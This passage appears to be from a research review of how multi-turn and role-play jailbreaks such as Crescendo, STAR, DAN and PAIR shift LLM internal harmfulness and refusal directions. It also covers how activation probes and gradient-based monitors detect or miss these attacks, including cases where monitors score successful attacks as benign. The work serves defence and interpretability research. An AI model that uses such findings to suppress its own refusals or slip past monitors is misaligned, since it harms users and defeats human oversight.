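$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Here $r$ is the difference between the average harmful and benign states for plain requests, and $\delta$ is the same difference inside the role-play. A score of 1 means the difference is as large as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. If $r$ were (3, 4) and $\delta$ were (3, 0), the score would be 9/25, or 0.36.

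Chowdhury and colleagues computed this score over the tokens of the request and over the template tokens that introduce the model's reply. In three models, they could compare requests that the model stopped refusing with requests that it still refused. When the model stopped refusing, the late-layer score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens. When it still refused, the score over the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. So most of the harmfulness signal was still present over the request, but little of it remained over the template tokens, and less remained there when the model complied than when it refused.

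When they added the missing difference back to the states at the start of the reply, refusal returned, in some settings for every request. Removing the corresponding component from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These figures are probably too high, because they used the same requests to compute and test the directions. The plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which complicates the comparison. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

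This evidence matches what Husieva and Alvarez describe much more closely than their own data does. The benign requests match the harmful ones by topic, and each measurement compares the same position. *SafeDepth* (2026) provides smaller-scale evidence for the same view. A probe could read harmful intent in a model's intermediate layers, yet changing how a later layer processed the prompt still turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases.

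But a role-play prompt states the harmful request openly, so the model would be expected to represent the harm at the tokens that state it. In a Crescendo conversation, the last message may name nothing harmful, and the model has to infer what the attacker wants from the earlier turns. The dispute is over whether the harmfulness signal is still present at the request in that case.

### Different jailbreaks, different internal changes

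Some single-message jailbreaks alter the model's representation of harmfulness. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds. DAN prompts tell the model to play a persona without rules, PAIR uses a second model to reword a request until it works, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. For successful examples of each, they took Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 27, before the model had written anything, and projected them onto the harmfulness and refusal directions.

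DAN showed the pattern that Husieva and Alvarez propose for escalation attacks, with high harmfulness and low refusal. CodeAttack was low on both and close to the benign prompts, as the benign-region view would predict. PAIR fit neither pattern. Its harmfulness projection was negative, lower than that of ordinary benign prompts, while its refusal projection was raised. The PAIR attacks had still succeeded, so a raised refusal projection before the reply doesn't guarantee a refusal.

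These signatures differ somewhat between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, DAN and PAIR had moderate to high projections on both directions, and only CodeAttack looked the same as on Llama. The harmful prompts used to derive the directions were direct requests from a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones were ordinary chat prompts, so the directions may also reflect differences in topic.

Chua and colleagues then computed a second pair of directions from the model's replies, averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each. The harmfulness direction compares harmful replies with benign ones, and the refusal direction compares refusals with harmful replies. (To get harmful replies to direct requests, they removed the refusal direction while the model was writing.) Along the new directions, replies to DAN and PAIR prompts clustered with other harmful replies, and replies to CodeAttack prompts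 lay in between. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it didn't recognise the request as harmful.

*TrajGuard* (2026), a detector that monitors hidden states during the reply, is based on a similar observation. Jailbreak states often overlap the benign region at the end of the prompt, then drift towards the harmful region as the model writes.

Both results are hard to reconcile with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that a Crescendo answer looks mostly benign after the full conversation. One possible reason is that a long innocent history affects the reply in a way that a single disguised prompt doesn't. The references also differ, since Chua and colleagues fitted theirs to the model's own replies, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used text from an uncensored model. "Recognises" may also be too strong a word for the finding in *HARC*, because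 hidden states computed from harmful text will naturally resemble those from other harmful text. The main plot also shows each kind of attack at the token position where its signal peaks, which makes the recovery look as large as possible.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to move together

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between the two directions, closing the gap should make them fail. *HARC* is named after a training method that tries to do this (the letters stand for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). On a harmful prompt, the central part of the loss is:

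$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine similarity between the state at the template token and the refusal direction, and $m$ is 0.5. A prompt with 0.6 on harmfulness and 0.1 on refusal, roughly the DAN pattern, has a loss of 0 for harmfulness plus 0.4 for refusal, so training pushes its refusal similarity up. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity to either direction. The loss has similar terms for the reply. Two more terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

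The table gives the results for four single-message attacks. PAP rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, and DeepInception wraps them in nested fiction. The numbers are average judge scores rescaled from 0 to 1. Chua and colleagues label them attack success rates, but 0.47 doesn't mean 47% of attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
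| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| PAP | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

Circuit breakers, which Chua and colleagues retrained for comparison, had average attack scores of 0.120 on Llama and 0.509 on Qwen. The new method barely changed general capability. Refusals of safe prompts on the XSTest benchmark fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. Attack scores also fell sharply on versions of the models with about 70 billion parameters, but these larger models refused safe prompts somewhat more often than before. Someone with access to the weights can easily undo the new method's protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

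The coupling terms seem to help. Ordinary refusal training plus the term that preserves harmless answers lowered the Llama average to 0.233 over three of the attacks (excluding DeepInception), and adding the coupling terms lowered it to 0.120. On Qwen, adding them lowered the average from 0.400 to 0.173. Applying them to both the prompt and the reply gave no better average than applying them to the prompt alone.

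It is less clear that these gains come from linking harmfulness to refusal. The loss raises each reading separately on harmful prompts and lowers each on harmless ones, without making either depend on the other. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but strengthening both signals might make a model equally resistant to these attacks whether or not one triggers the other.

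Chua and colleagues didn't test the method on any escalation attack. They cite Crescendo and include multi-turn dialogue among the threats they consider, but all four attacks in their evaluation are single prompts. Testing a model trained this way against Crescendo would be informative because the method struggles with CodeAttack, whose prompts barely register on either direction, and the training had little to strengthen. If Husieva and Alvarez are right that harmfulness rises during an escalation attack, the method should work about as well against Crescendo as it does against PAIR and PAP. If the conversation instead keeps the model in a benign region, the method should struggle with Crescendo about as much as it did with CodeAttack.

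## The view that refusal falls at the start and stays low

On the remaining view, the attacker's framing at the start of an escalation attack takes the model across the boundary between refusing and complying, and the later turns only have to keep it there. This view is about refusal alone, so it is compatible with either of the others. The refusal reading might fall because the framed request looks benign to the model, as Bullwinkel and colleagues would expect, or the model might represent the harm clearly and still not refuse, as Husieva and Alvarez hold. In either case, a monitor that looks for refusal weakening over many turns would detect very little, because the fall would be nearly over by turn 1.

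Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, reached this view using their own attack, STAR, which uses a role framing and keeps refusals out of the conversation history. A GPT-4o judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report success rates of 89.0% for STAR, 85.5% for X-Teaming, 79.0% for ActorAttack and 60.0% for Crescendo.

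### A steep first step

Li and colleagues built their refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues had, as a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at a token after the instruction. They then projected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hidden states onto this direction at every layer. For direct harmful requests, the projection peaked around layer 12. During STAR conversations it was lower throughout the network, with the largest gap also around layer 12. The figures they report are for the final layer:

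| Input | Projection on the refusal direction | Change from the previous row | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.35 | | |
| STAR, turn 1 | 0.13 | −2.22 | 94% |
| STAR, turn 2 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 2% |
| STAR, turn 3 | −0.0081 | −0.0881 | 4% |

About 94% of the fall in refusal comes in the first step, and the readings barely drop after that. In the abstract, Li and colleagues call this a "monotonic drift away from refusal-related representations", which is true, since each reading is lower than the one before, but suggests a steady decline. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a successful attack "does not require gradual erosion of the safety boundary", which fits their numbers much better.

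They attribute the decline to the model conditioning on its own earlier compliant replies. If they took the turn 1 reading before the model replied, the model had no earlier replies to condition on, so this explanation could account for at most the remaining 6%.

Li and colleagues also plotted each conversation's path across a "refusal region" and a "compliance region". STAR conversations jumped from the refusal region to the compliance region in a single step and then moved only slightly. ActorAttack and X-Teaming conversations took shorter steps, stayed near the boundary and repeatedly moved back towards the refusal region. Even the strongest of these conversations kept clearly positive refusal projections.

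This contrast both supports and limits the view. X-Teaming succeeded almost as often as STAR on the same model, and ActorAttack was only ten points behind. So a model can give the harmful answer while its refusal projection is still well above zero, as happened with the PAIR prompts in *HARC*. The collapse in refusal at turn 1 may explain how STAR works but not how escalation attacks work in general. Li and colleagues report no projections for Crescendo, which opens with a general question and doesn't depend on a role.

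### What the first drop compares

The 2.35 reading comes from a direct request, which the model never receives during a STAR conversation. The input at turn 1 differs from that request in wording and length as well as framing. Within the conversation, the projection falls only from 0.13 to −0.0081. A low reading at turn 1 wouldn't be surprising for an attack that opens with a harmless question, because there would be nothing to refuse.

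A fair comparison would keep the request the same and change only what surrounds it. Chowdhury and colleagues did this in their role-play experiment, which suggests that a framing can weaken the refusal signal on its own. An extra turn alone doesn't seem to weaken it much. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which describes a method for steering models towards more constructive refusals, reports a test with one harmless exchange on the same topic before an unchanged harmful request. The share of requests that triggered its refusal-based detector fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. The large first drop under STAR therefore probably comes from the role and the new wording, although the test added only one harmless exchange.

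It is also unclear where the boundary lies. Li and colleagues don't give a projection for harmless requests, and zero has no special meaning on this scale because harmless requests can also have positive projections. The slightly negative reading at turn 3 therefore doesn't mark a crossing of that boundary. They note that ordinary technical and creative conversations have low refusal projections.

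The measurements cover one small model. Li and colleagues don't report how many conversations the four figures are based on or how much the readings varied. They also don't report which token they used, although Zhao and colleagues' results show that this choice matters a great deal.

### Why refusal stays low

The second part of the view is that later turns keep refusal low. STAR partly guarantees this result because its readings at turns 2 and 3 come from conversations whose histories exclude refusals. Li and colleagues found that inserting a refusal made compliance less likely, so a conversation that kept its refusals might well have moved back up the refusal direction.

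The role framing also remains in the input at every turn, so it alone could be keeping the later refusal readings low. The later turns still seem to matter a lot for whether the attack succeeds, even though they barely move the refusal projection. Removing the history lowered STAR's success rate by 25.5 percentage points, while removing the role lowered it by 17.8. Something the projection doesn't capture may be changing during those turns.

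Li and colleagues suggest that names introduced with the role act as "anchors" that abruptly switch the model into playing it. They point to sharp peaks at those tokens, but they variously describe the plotted quantity as mutual information between the prompt and the generated text's representations, cosine similarity between the two, and mutual information between hidden states and the outcome. These are very different measurements, so it is hard to know what the peaks mean.

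### The problem with the plotted regions

The picture of a leap between two regions comes from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The method prioritizes keeping each point close to its original neighbours over preserving other distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one can't always infer from the plot how well separated the original clusters were.

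Their proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change which plots t-SNE can produce. Suppose points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 10 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 gives 10,001 and 10,100, or distances of about 100.0 and 100.5. Points in different groups are now barely farther apart than points in the same group, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same two clusters.

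Bergam and colleagues also show that t-SNE can't depict extreme outliers, and in their experiments it often placed distant points inside an ordinary cluster. A role-play conversation might produce hidden states unlike those of plain requests, whether refused or answered, and the plot could still place them in the compliance region. The projections are better evidence than the plot because Li and colleagues computed them in the original space.

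### Personas without escalation

If an opening role causes most of the drop in refusal, it should have some effect without any escalation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this by keeping the attack text fixed and changing only the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Five system prompts each gave the model one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits. In 18 of the 21 combinations of seven models and three single-message attacks, at least one personality raised the attack's success rate.

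Some of the changes were large. A conscientious personality raised one attack's success on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, while an agreeable one cut another attack's success on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. But harmful requests sent without an attack failed every time, whatever the personality. An ordinary persona apparently makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak but isn't enough to jailbreak it on its own. STAR's roles may do more because the attacker tailors them to the request.

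Park and colleagues then recorded the hidden states of Llama-2-13B at the last input token under one attack, using 50 requests under six conditions (the five personalities and no personality). They trained a linear probe to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The average projection for each condition correlated positively with its success rate, at 0.94 in the main analysis and 0.963 at layer 4.

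The correlation of 0.963 appears to be based on just five personalities. Park and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009, which is about what five points would produce. Six points would give roughly 0.002.

The correlation is also partly built in, because the probe was trained on the outcomes it was then compared with. The attack succeeded on 19 of the 50 requests under the "open" personality and on 3 under the "agreeable" one, so a probe that detected only the system prompt would score the open personality higher. The probe must have learned more than that, because predicting from the condition alone would give an AUROC of about 0.67, based on the reported success rates, and the probe's was at least 0.971. However, the same 50 requests appear under all six conditions, so it may also have learned which requests were easy to jailbreak.

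A tougher test used fifteen everyday role prompts that people had shared online. Success rates ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor, compared with 14% for no role. The probe trained on the personalities still had an AUROC of 0.890, but the correlation with success fell to 0.61. This is reasonable evidence that roles shift the hidden states in a way that predicts success. It is less clear that the shift is in refusal, because the probe separates successes from failures, much like the stand-in that Husieva and Alvarez used.

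### Is refusal downstream of persona?

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, directly changed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed the models either to answer fully or to withhold information, and used the difference between the mean hidden states under the two instructions as a "compliant persona" direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. In some runs, they also removed the hidden states' component along this direction at a chosen layer. The table shows how often the models refused.

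| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, and removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, and removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, and removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, and removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, and a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal, but that the persona determines in the late layers whether the model expresses it. The removal results support this less than they seem to. Removing the direction at layer 20 largely undoes the addition just made at that layer. Removal at layer 18 comes two layers too early to undo it, and by layer 24 the model has had several layers to act on the added vector. A random direction in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with that vector, so removing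 one should make little difference.

Llama also became less compliant than the fall in refusals suggests. With the persona direction added, 42.2% of its replies were harmful and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. And because the "withhold" instructions included telling the model to refuse, the direction may represent willingness to answer more than a persona in the usual sense. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it isn't simply the refusal direction reversed. Even so, adding 10 units of the Llama direction would lower the refusal projection by 1.8.

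Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction alongside the persona. In Llama, adding it at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%. This difference may not show that the persona acts late, because the early addition seems to disrupt refusal by itself. When they removed the persona at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9% of requests without the early addition and only 31.9% with it. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their claim on the removal results.

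Zhong and Li's account doesn't fit easily with Li and colleagues' measurements. Under STAR, the refusal projection was lower throughout the network, with the widest gap around layer 12, so the signal seems to have been weak well before the late layers. Zhong and Li added their persona at layer 20, which couldn't have changed layer 12 while the model read the prompt. A role written into the prompt is present from the first layer, so it could act both around layer 12 and in the late layers.

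Experiments on role-play prompts give some support to a separate persona effect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a persona direction with a cosine similarity of −0.30 to the refusal direction. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, strengthening refusal alone lowered the success rate of role-play attacks to 30.0%, and also removing the persona direction lowered it to 17.5%. The same combination was much less effective on Mistral-7B, where the success rate fell from 86.0% to 51.0%.

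The closing instructions in a role framing may matter more than the persona. Chowdhury and colleagues split their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tested every combination with the same system message. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 percentage points, and then adding the persona raised it by another 12.4.

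## Whether the final harmful request looks benign to the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe on single exchanges and found that it mostly classifies Crescendo answers as benign when the full conversation is included. Husieva and Alvarez found that attacks become easier to distinguish from harmless conversations as they go on. Both findings could be true of the same conversation, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured which side of the probe's boundary a hidden state falls on, while Husieva and Alvarez measured how well a score separates attacks from harmless conversations at the same stage.

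### Position and separability in an invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose researchers fit a harmfulness direction on single requests, and projections along it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Harmful requests average 4 and benign ones average 0, so the boundary goes halfway between them, at 2. Only about 2% of the single requests in each group fall on the wrong side.

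The researchers then apply the same direction to escalation attacks and to benign dialogues of the same length:

| Stage | Average for attacks | Average for benign dialogues | AUROC | Attacks on the benign side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 | 96% |
| Last turn | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.94 | 79% |

To get the AUROC, pick one attack and one benign dialogue at random and subtract the benign projection from the attack's. On average, the result equals the gap between the two groups. Each projection has a variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The AUROC is the chance that the difference is above zero:

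$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. At the early turn the gap is 0.3, so $z = 0.3/1.41 = 0.21$ and the AUROC is 0.58. At the last turn the gap is 2.2, so $z = 2.2/1.41 = 1.56$ and the AUROC is 0.94.

The share of attacks on the benign side depends only on the attacks and the boundary:

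$$\text{share on the benign side} = \Phi(2 - \mu_{\text{attack}})$$

The share of attacks that fall where harmless single requests fall is 96%, or Φ(1.7), at the early turn and 79%, or Φ(0.8), at the last turn. So most attacks still fall there at the end, even though they are by then easy to tell from benign dialogues.

The gap between the groups grew by 1.9 because the attacks moved 0.9 towards the harmful side and the benign dialogues moved 1.0 the other way. The AUROC would have risen to the same 0.94 if the attacks had stayed at 0.3 and the benign dialogues had fallen to −1.9, so a rising AUROC doesn't show that the model represents the attacks as more harmful than before. Likewise, a state's shift towards the benign side as a conversation gets longer doesn't show that the sign of an attack has faded, because harmless conversations may have moved just as far.

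In this example, a monitor that used the single-turn boundary would catch only 21% of attacks at the last turn. With a cut-off of 0.1, halfway between the two last-turn averages, it would catch 86% and wrongly flag 14% of benign dialogues. But the same cut-off would flag 46% of benign single requests, so the monitor would have to account for how far the conversation had gone. The model's own refusals may also depend on a fixed level, learned mainly from single requests. If so, most of these attacks would get through even though an outside monitor could spot them.

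*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a real case involving single prompts. It compares two harm probes on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous. One probe was trained on harmful requests from AdvBench alone, and the other on AdvBench plus another collection.

| Training data for the probe | Average score, unsafe prompts | Average score, safe prompts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
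|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 12% |
| AdvBench and a further collection | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 64% |

The extra training data raised both averages by 0.40, so the AUROC hardly changed while false alarms rose fivefold. The AdvBench probe averaged 0.97 on AdvBench's harmful requests but only 0.49 on XSTest's unsafe ones, so a change of wording was enough to roughly halve its average score on harmful requests, even without a conversation.

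### Different statistics and different tokens

Bullwinkel and colleagues report only position. They couldn't calculate separability because they had no benign conversations to compare with their five attacks. The answer at the end of any long, friendly conversation may move towards the benign side of their probe's boundary. If so, the shift they found would be a general effect of conversation, which the attack would benefit from.

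Husieva and Alvarez did build a direction from single requests and apply it to conversations, but they report AUROCs rather than how many attacks crossed the boundary between harmful and benign single requests. The AUROCs would be much the same whether the attacks ended at 1.2, as in the invented example, or at 5.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also measure representations in the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez measure them at the end of the user's message, and the *TrajGuard* results show that measurements at these two points can differ. "Looks benign to the model" could therefore refer to any of four measurements (position or separability, at the request or in the reply), and each study provides one.

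### Scoring the user's messages by their gradients

The gradient study by Sheta and colleagues provides evidence that doesn't depend on either view's method. They use GradSafe's scoring rule unchanged:

$$S(x) = \cos\!\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\, \mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\, t),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is the text to be scored followed by "Sure", and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives that opening a low probability. The gradient covers only a small set of safety-critical weights, $\theta_S$. The average unsafe gradient, $g_{\text{unsafe}}$, comes from isolated requests, so it is another single-turn reference.

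They score a conversation by sliding a window along the user's messages and keeping the highest score. With a window of three, for example, they score the fourth message together with the second and third. "One turn" and "three turns" in their results are window widths, so a fall from one to the other doesn't mean the attack looked more innocent as it went on.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B for two kinds of attack, each compared with the same 2,000 real conversations from WildChat:

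| Attacks | One message | Two | Three | Seven | All messages as one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 537 written by people | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

An AUROC of 0.31 means that the detector scores a randomly chosen ordinary chat as more dangerous than a randomly chosen successful attack 69% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.35, so chance doesn't explain the result. Reversing the detector's scores wouldn't help, because it would then miss most of the attacks written by people.

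The ordinary chats are longer, which tends to raise their highest scores, but this can't be the whole explanation. The AUROC is still only 0.32 when all the messages form one text and there is no highest score to take.

Sheta and colleagues examined the successful attacks and suggest four reasons for the low scores:

- The messages are neutral and formal, without the commands or strange strings of characters found in many jailbreak prompts.
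- The unsafe material is usually in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't see.
- Harmless early messages dilute whatever small cue the later ones contain.
- Real chats can include emotionally intense, adversarial-looking or policy-sensitive discussion, which may produce stronger unsafe gradients than Crescendo's polished prompts.

Dilution could lower an attack's score to the level of harmless text, but it doesn't explain why attacks score lower than ordinary chats. The wording of the messages and the choice of comparison conversations explain that better. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates and role-play tests among the "benign" WildChat conversations and deliberately kept them because real traffic contains them. Llama Guard 3, which reads the text but not Llama 3.1's internal states, ranked the successful attacks even lower, with an AUROC of 0.14 on individual messages.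 This suggests that much of the effect is in the text itself and isn't specific to how the target model represents it.

### The same detector on direct requests

Does the detector fail because of the goals or because of the way Crescendo pursues them? The published figures allow a rough answer. Besides the 149 successes, 51 attacks crashed when the attacker's prompt grew too long. Sheta and colleagues also report results for all 200 goals, with each crashed attack replaced by its goal as one direct request. The AUROC of a mixed group is the average of its parts, weighted by size, so one can work out the figure for the 51 direct requests:

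$$\frac{200 \times 0.5856 - 149 \times 0.5018}{51} \approx 0.83$$

That figure is for single messages, and the same calculation with all the messages joined into one text gives 0.93. So the detector does well when a goal like these is stated outright and fails when Crescendo spreads it over a conversation. The two groups have different goals, but both sets come from the same benchmark, and the crashes probably had little to do with how recognisable the goals were.

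The rise from 0.83 to 0.93 is also a real example of AUROC changing because the benign scores changed. Direct requests contain only one message, so the window setting can't have affected their scores. The ordinary chats must have scored lower when their messages were combined. The successful Crescendo attacks' scores evidently fell even further, because their AUROC against the same chats dropped from 0.50 to 0.32.

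Although these results are AUROCs, they are more relevant to the benign-region view. The reference comes from isolated prompts, and compared with it, a successful Crescendo attacker's messages look no more dangerous than ordinary traffic. The results don't conflict with Husieva and Alvarez's rising AUROC, which was measured on the model's hidden states over the whole conversation, including replies, along directions fitted to conversations.

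The gradient score may not measure harmfulness alone, either. It is based on the weight changes that would make "Sure" more likely, which could relate as much to refusal as to harm. The method's performance also depends heavily on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, even the attacks written by people had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.59, and combining all the messages worked best instead of worst. Sheta and colleagues didn't test Crescendo on Qwen, so the Crescendo result comes from only one model.

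They tried building the reference from conversations, which Husieva and Alvarez's results suggest should help. This gave an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original reference. But that pilot had only 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, so a difference this small means very little.

### Measuring the change from the start of the conversation

If conversations start at different points on a scale, or drift along it for harmless reasons, a fixed boundary will misclassify many of them. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) instead measures how far each conversation has moved from its own starting point, to detect people trying to extract private information from an AI assistant.

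They define the "activation velocity" at turn $t$ as the change in the hidden state since the previous turn. They train a linear probe on these changes, which gives a direction $w$, and add up the changes along it:

$$v_t = a_t - a_{t-1}, \qquad C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} v_k \cdot w$$

Here $a_t$ is the hidden state at one layer after the model has processed the conversation up to turn $t$. If $C_t$ passes a threshold, the system refuses before the model replies.

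The name suggests that the route matters, but the intermediate states cancel out of the sum:

$$C_t = (a_t - a_0) \cdot w$$

Suppose the states project to 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 along $w$. The changes are 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 1.1, the same as 1.6 minus 0.5. A conversation that jumped from 0.5 to 1.6 and stayed there would get the same total. Das and Fioretto acknowledge in an appendix that the sum is the displacement from the starting state. The individual steps matter only in training the probe.

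Even training the probe on total displacement instead of steps seems to make little difference. On Qwen2.5 32B, the probe trained on steps raised one false alarm on the privacy conversations and caught every attack in a separate Crescendo test. The probe trained on displacement made no mistakes on the privacy conversations but missed two Crescendo attacks. The paper describes this comparison as preliminary.

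Measuring change would help in the invented example. From the early turn to the last, the average attack rises by 0.9 and the average benign dialogue falls by 1.0. A threshold of zero change classifies both averages correctly, even though the attacks are still well below the single-turn boundary. Das and Fioretto report a similar pattern, in which the totals for attacks and benign conversations move in opposite directions. This is partly because they trained the probe to give positive values to steps from attacks and negative values to steps from benign conversations.

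### How well the change detects attacks

In the main multi-turn test, a simulated insurance agent or job interviewer tries to get the assistant to reveal something it should keep private. Das and Fioretto used three models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On all three, the probe classified every test conversation correctly by turn 4 at the latest in the insurance scenario and by turn 6 in the interview scenario. The earliest insurance leak also came at turn 4, while the earliest interview leak came at turn 15, nine turns after the probe had classified every conversation correctly.

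These perfect scores come from very small tests. Each scenario has 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, and 30% of them are held out, so each test set has about 12 conversations. A detector that was right only 78% of the time would still get 12 out of 12 about once in 20 tries.

A harder test used mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions so that the attacker can piece the answers together. On 60 test conversations, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 85%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, including hate speech and criminal advice, so this test is more relevant to harmful requests than the privacy test. But a mosaic attack doesn't have to escalate, and no single answer has to contain all the harmful content.

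Das and Fioretto say that probes trained on single-turn attacks didn't work when applied directly to multi-turn ones, but they give no figures. If that is right, the hidden states contained enough information to identify the attacks, but a single-turn reference didn't capture it. This matches the invented example and supports both Husieva and Alvarez's claim about separability and Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that single-turn defences don't transfer.

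It is much weaker evidence about harmfulness. The probe learned from labelled conversations and may have learned to detect the attackers' manner, such as persistent questioning. Privacy violations may also have little in common with harmfulness inside these models. On GPT-OSS 20B, a general harmfulness probe did no better than chance at several layers when Das and Fioretto gave it single prompts asking for private information. On Qwen2.5 32B, even the directions for the insurance and interview scenarios were nearly perpendicular to each other. A model's state can therefore look benign because the reference concerns a different kind of harm, as may have happened with Bullwinkel and colleagues' firearm conversation.

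A fixed boundary can also misclassify harmless conversations as dangerous. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) scored 14 synthetic escalation attacks and 30 benign conversations using the internal representations of a small guard model, separate from the model under attack. A rule that flagged any message scoring 1 or more caught every attack but also flagged 73% of the benign conversations. The average benign score stayed just below this threshold across turns, between 0.92 and 0.99, while the average attack score rose from 0.94 to 1.51. A rule that required both a rising trend and a high final score caught all 14 attacks and flagged 6.7% of the benign conversations.

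Jin concludes that the trend separates the two groups and the level doesn't, but the level seems to do reasonably well with the right threshold. On a larger set of conversations, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.2 cut false alarms from 65% to 15% without missing any more attacks. Four human-written Crescendo scripts also scored above 1.15 from their opening message, so the trend wasn't needed to catch them. The scores show that conversations can be highly separable even when the single-turn boundary is uninformative, but they come from a separate guard model, so they don't show how a target model represents an attack.

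### The measurement still missing

None of these studies reports both position and separability, at both the request and the reply, for the same conversations. For the request, Husieva and Alvarez already have attacks, benign dialogues from the same attackers, and projections along a direction fitted to single requests. They would only need to mark the single-turn boundary on that scale and count how many conversations of each kind fall on either side at each turn. For the reply, someone would have to repeat Bullwinkel and colleagues' test with benign conversations of similar length and subject, to see whether the final answers in those conversations also move towards the benign side.

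At the end of the user's last message, the results could come out in four ways:

| Position of most attacks | Easy to tell from benign dialogues | Hard to tell from benign dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side of the single-turn boundary | The model represents the harm and answers anyway, as Husieva and Alvarez propose | Benign dialogues have crossed the boundary too, so it no longer indicates harm |
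| Benign side | A monitor fitted to conversations could detect the attack, but one fitted to single requests would miss it | The conversation has hidden the harm, as the strongest form of the benign-region view requires |

The bottom-left result looks the most likely for Crescendo. Husieva and Alvarez found that attacks become easy to separate, and judging by the gradient scores, the attacker's messages seem to stay on the benign side by a single-turn standard. In the plots by Tang and colleagues, added history also moved harmful requests slightly towards harmless ones. But this inference combines results from different models, attacks and kinds of measurement, and a direct count could easily show that it is wrong.

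## Whether the history or the last message moves the representation

A harmfulness or refusal reading may change during an attack because the history has grown or because the newest message is different. To separate these causes, researchers keep the last message or the final answer fixed and vary what comes before it. If the reading still changes, the cause is something in the history, which could be its subject, length or tone, or the model's own replies.

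Bullwinkel and colleagues and Husieva and Alvarez both ran tests of this kind. Between them they cover four of the six basic combinations:

| What comes first | The attacker's own last message | The harmful goal stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| The attack so far | Both studies | Neither |
| Harmless filler | Neither | Husieva and Alvarez |
| Nothing | Both studies | Both studies |

Moving down a column changes only the history, and moving along a row changes only the last message. A diagonal move changes both, so it can't show which one mattered.

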